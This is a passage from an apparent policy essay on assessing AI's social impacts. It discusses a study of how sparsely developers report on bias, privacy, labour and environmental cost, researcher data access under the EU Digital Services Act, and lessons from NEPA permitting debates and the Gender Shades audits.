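Without such a duty, developers publish little about social impact. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined reports that accompanied the release of 186 models from 2018 to 2025, as well as 248 later sources, such as academic papers and online rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came from outsiders, 17 came from developers, and 20 contained results from both.

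The researchers looked for the seven topics that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed for a model with no particular application. They scored each topic from 0 to 3:

- 0 means the report contains no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly.

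Developers' release reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside studies scored 2.64. The difference is real, but much of it comes from topics the developers left out. A release report scores 0 for every topic it omits, while outside studies mostly count only for the topics they examined. The study's tables imply that release reports covered a topic about a third of the time and averaged about 1.7 when they did. The outside scores may also be higher because the researchers searched for peer-reviewed papers, which tend to be detailed.

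| Topic | Share of release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Labour of people who label data and moderate content | 92% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Environmental cost | 59% |
| Financial cost | 54% |
| Sensitive content | 50% |

Outsiders can't fill all these gaps. They supplied no results on labour, because usually only the developer knows who labelled the data and what they earned. About half of their results concerned sensitive content, such as hate speech. An outsider can test for that by sending prompts to a model, and companies attend to it because it can damage their reputations.

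Reporting on bias and environmental impact has also declined. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The trend is uneven, and average scores rose again in the third quarter of 2025. Interviews with ten people from developers helped explain the gaps in reporting. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said evaluations often ran only if they helped the business "or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but both comments fit the published record.

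The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the sample, although they applied the same rules to every model. Most importantly, the study left out effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of power, which a report written at release could not have measured.

### Who can see the data

Reuel and colleagues recommend laws that make developers disclose more, along with steady funding and better access for independent evaluators. The usual objection is that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system can have commercial value, but they doubt that this applies to the system's existence, its purpose or the results of an agency's assessment. They advise agencies to raise the issue before signing a contract, while the supplier still wants the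 sale. A school system could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the supplier let independent researchers study how pupils used it.

User privacy is a more serious obstacle for chatbots. A conversation about a marriage may identify the user's husband even after someone deletes the names. Companies could publish only totals, but then outsiders couldn't check how the companies had classified the conversations. Researchers could instead send their analysis to the company, which would run it on the conversations and return only the results. A few researchers could check a small sample of the conversations in a secure room. Some users will also donate their conversations.

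Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a national regulator for private data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative. The rules for private data took effect in October 2025.

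The Act also lets researchers collect data that is already public on these services. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this right. So the access rules have some force, at least when a violation is clear.

The data access rules in the EU's Digital Services Act already allow researchers to study how AI-generated material spreads on large social networks. They would cover a chatbot only after the European Commission designated it under the Act. If the Commission designated it because of its search function, the developer might argue that researchers could see data about searches but not about emotional conversations. Legislators could avoid that dispute by explicitly extending the right of access to widely used chatbots. Since each request concerns a particular service, researchers would still have to combine data from several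 companies to study cumulative effects.

### Paperwork or better decisions

An assessment might change nothing even with good data. Critics of the US National Environmental Policy Act think it mostly produces paperwork. Yglesias (2026), in *NEPA is not an environmental protection law*, points out that the act doesn't limit any pollutant and applies equally to projects that help the environment and projects that harm it. It also favours whatever already exists, since a new railway may need a review while the old motorway beside it does not. An AI law could have the same fault if it applied only to new products, as the EU's high-risk rules largely will.

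The law professor Eric Biber replied the same day in *NEPA is an environmental protection law* (2026). He argues that procedure and substance are hard to separate because procedure shapes the outcome. Reisman and colleagues similarly report that NEPA has been credited with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values.

Some of the best evidence that procedure changes decisions comes from a critic. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, finds that infrastructure developers consistently say permitting affects when and whether they invest. Some avoid projects that are likely to end up in court. These effects aren't necessarily good for the environment, because a company might drop either a destructive mine or a useful power line.

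Bagley concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders construction, but that nobody can reliably estimate by how much. Researchers can't count the projects that nobody proposed, and officials might do much of the same work without the law. The same problems make the benefits hard to estimate reliably. In the American audit of the 1980s, agencies generally carried out the protective measures they had promised, but they might have taken some of them anyway.

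In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and a colleague found that commercial face-analysis systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the companies in that study with others it had not covered. Metcalf and colleagues report that the systems from the first group were now significantly less biased. No law had required the companies to change, so publicity from a credible outsider was probably enough. Publicity may work less well for slow, diffuse effects on society.

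Procedural duties therefore seem most likely to improve decisions when someone outside the company can see the findings and respond to them. But the power to sue also produces much of the paperwork. Bagley finds that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from agencies and developers protecting themselves against a bad result in court, because they can never be sure they have studied enough.

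A law on AI could limit that problem by letting people sue over clear failures, such as a company never publishing an assessment or unlawfully withholding data, and having an independent reviewer handle arguments about whether the company should have studied one more effect. Delay would also matter less than it does for a railway, because a chatbot already on sale can stay there while the case continues. But its developer would then have little incentive to resolve the case quickly unless the regulator could impose fines or restrict the product in the meantime.
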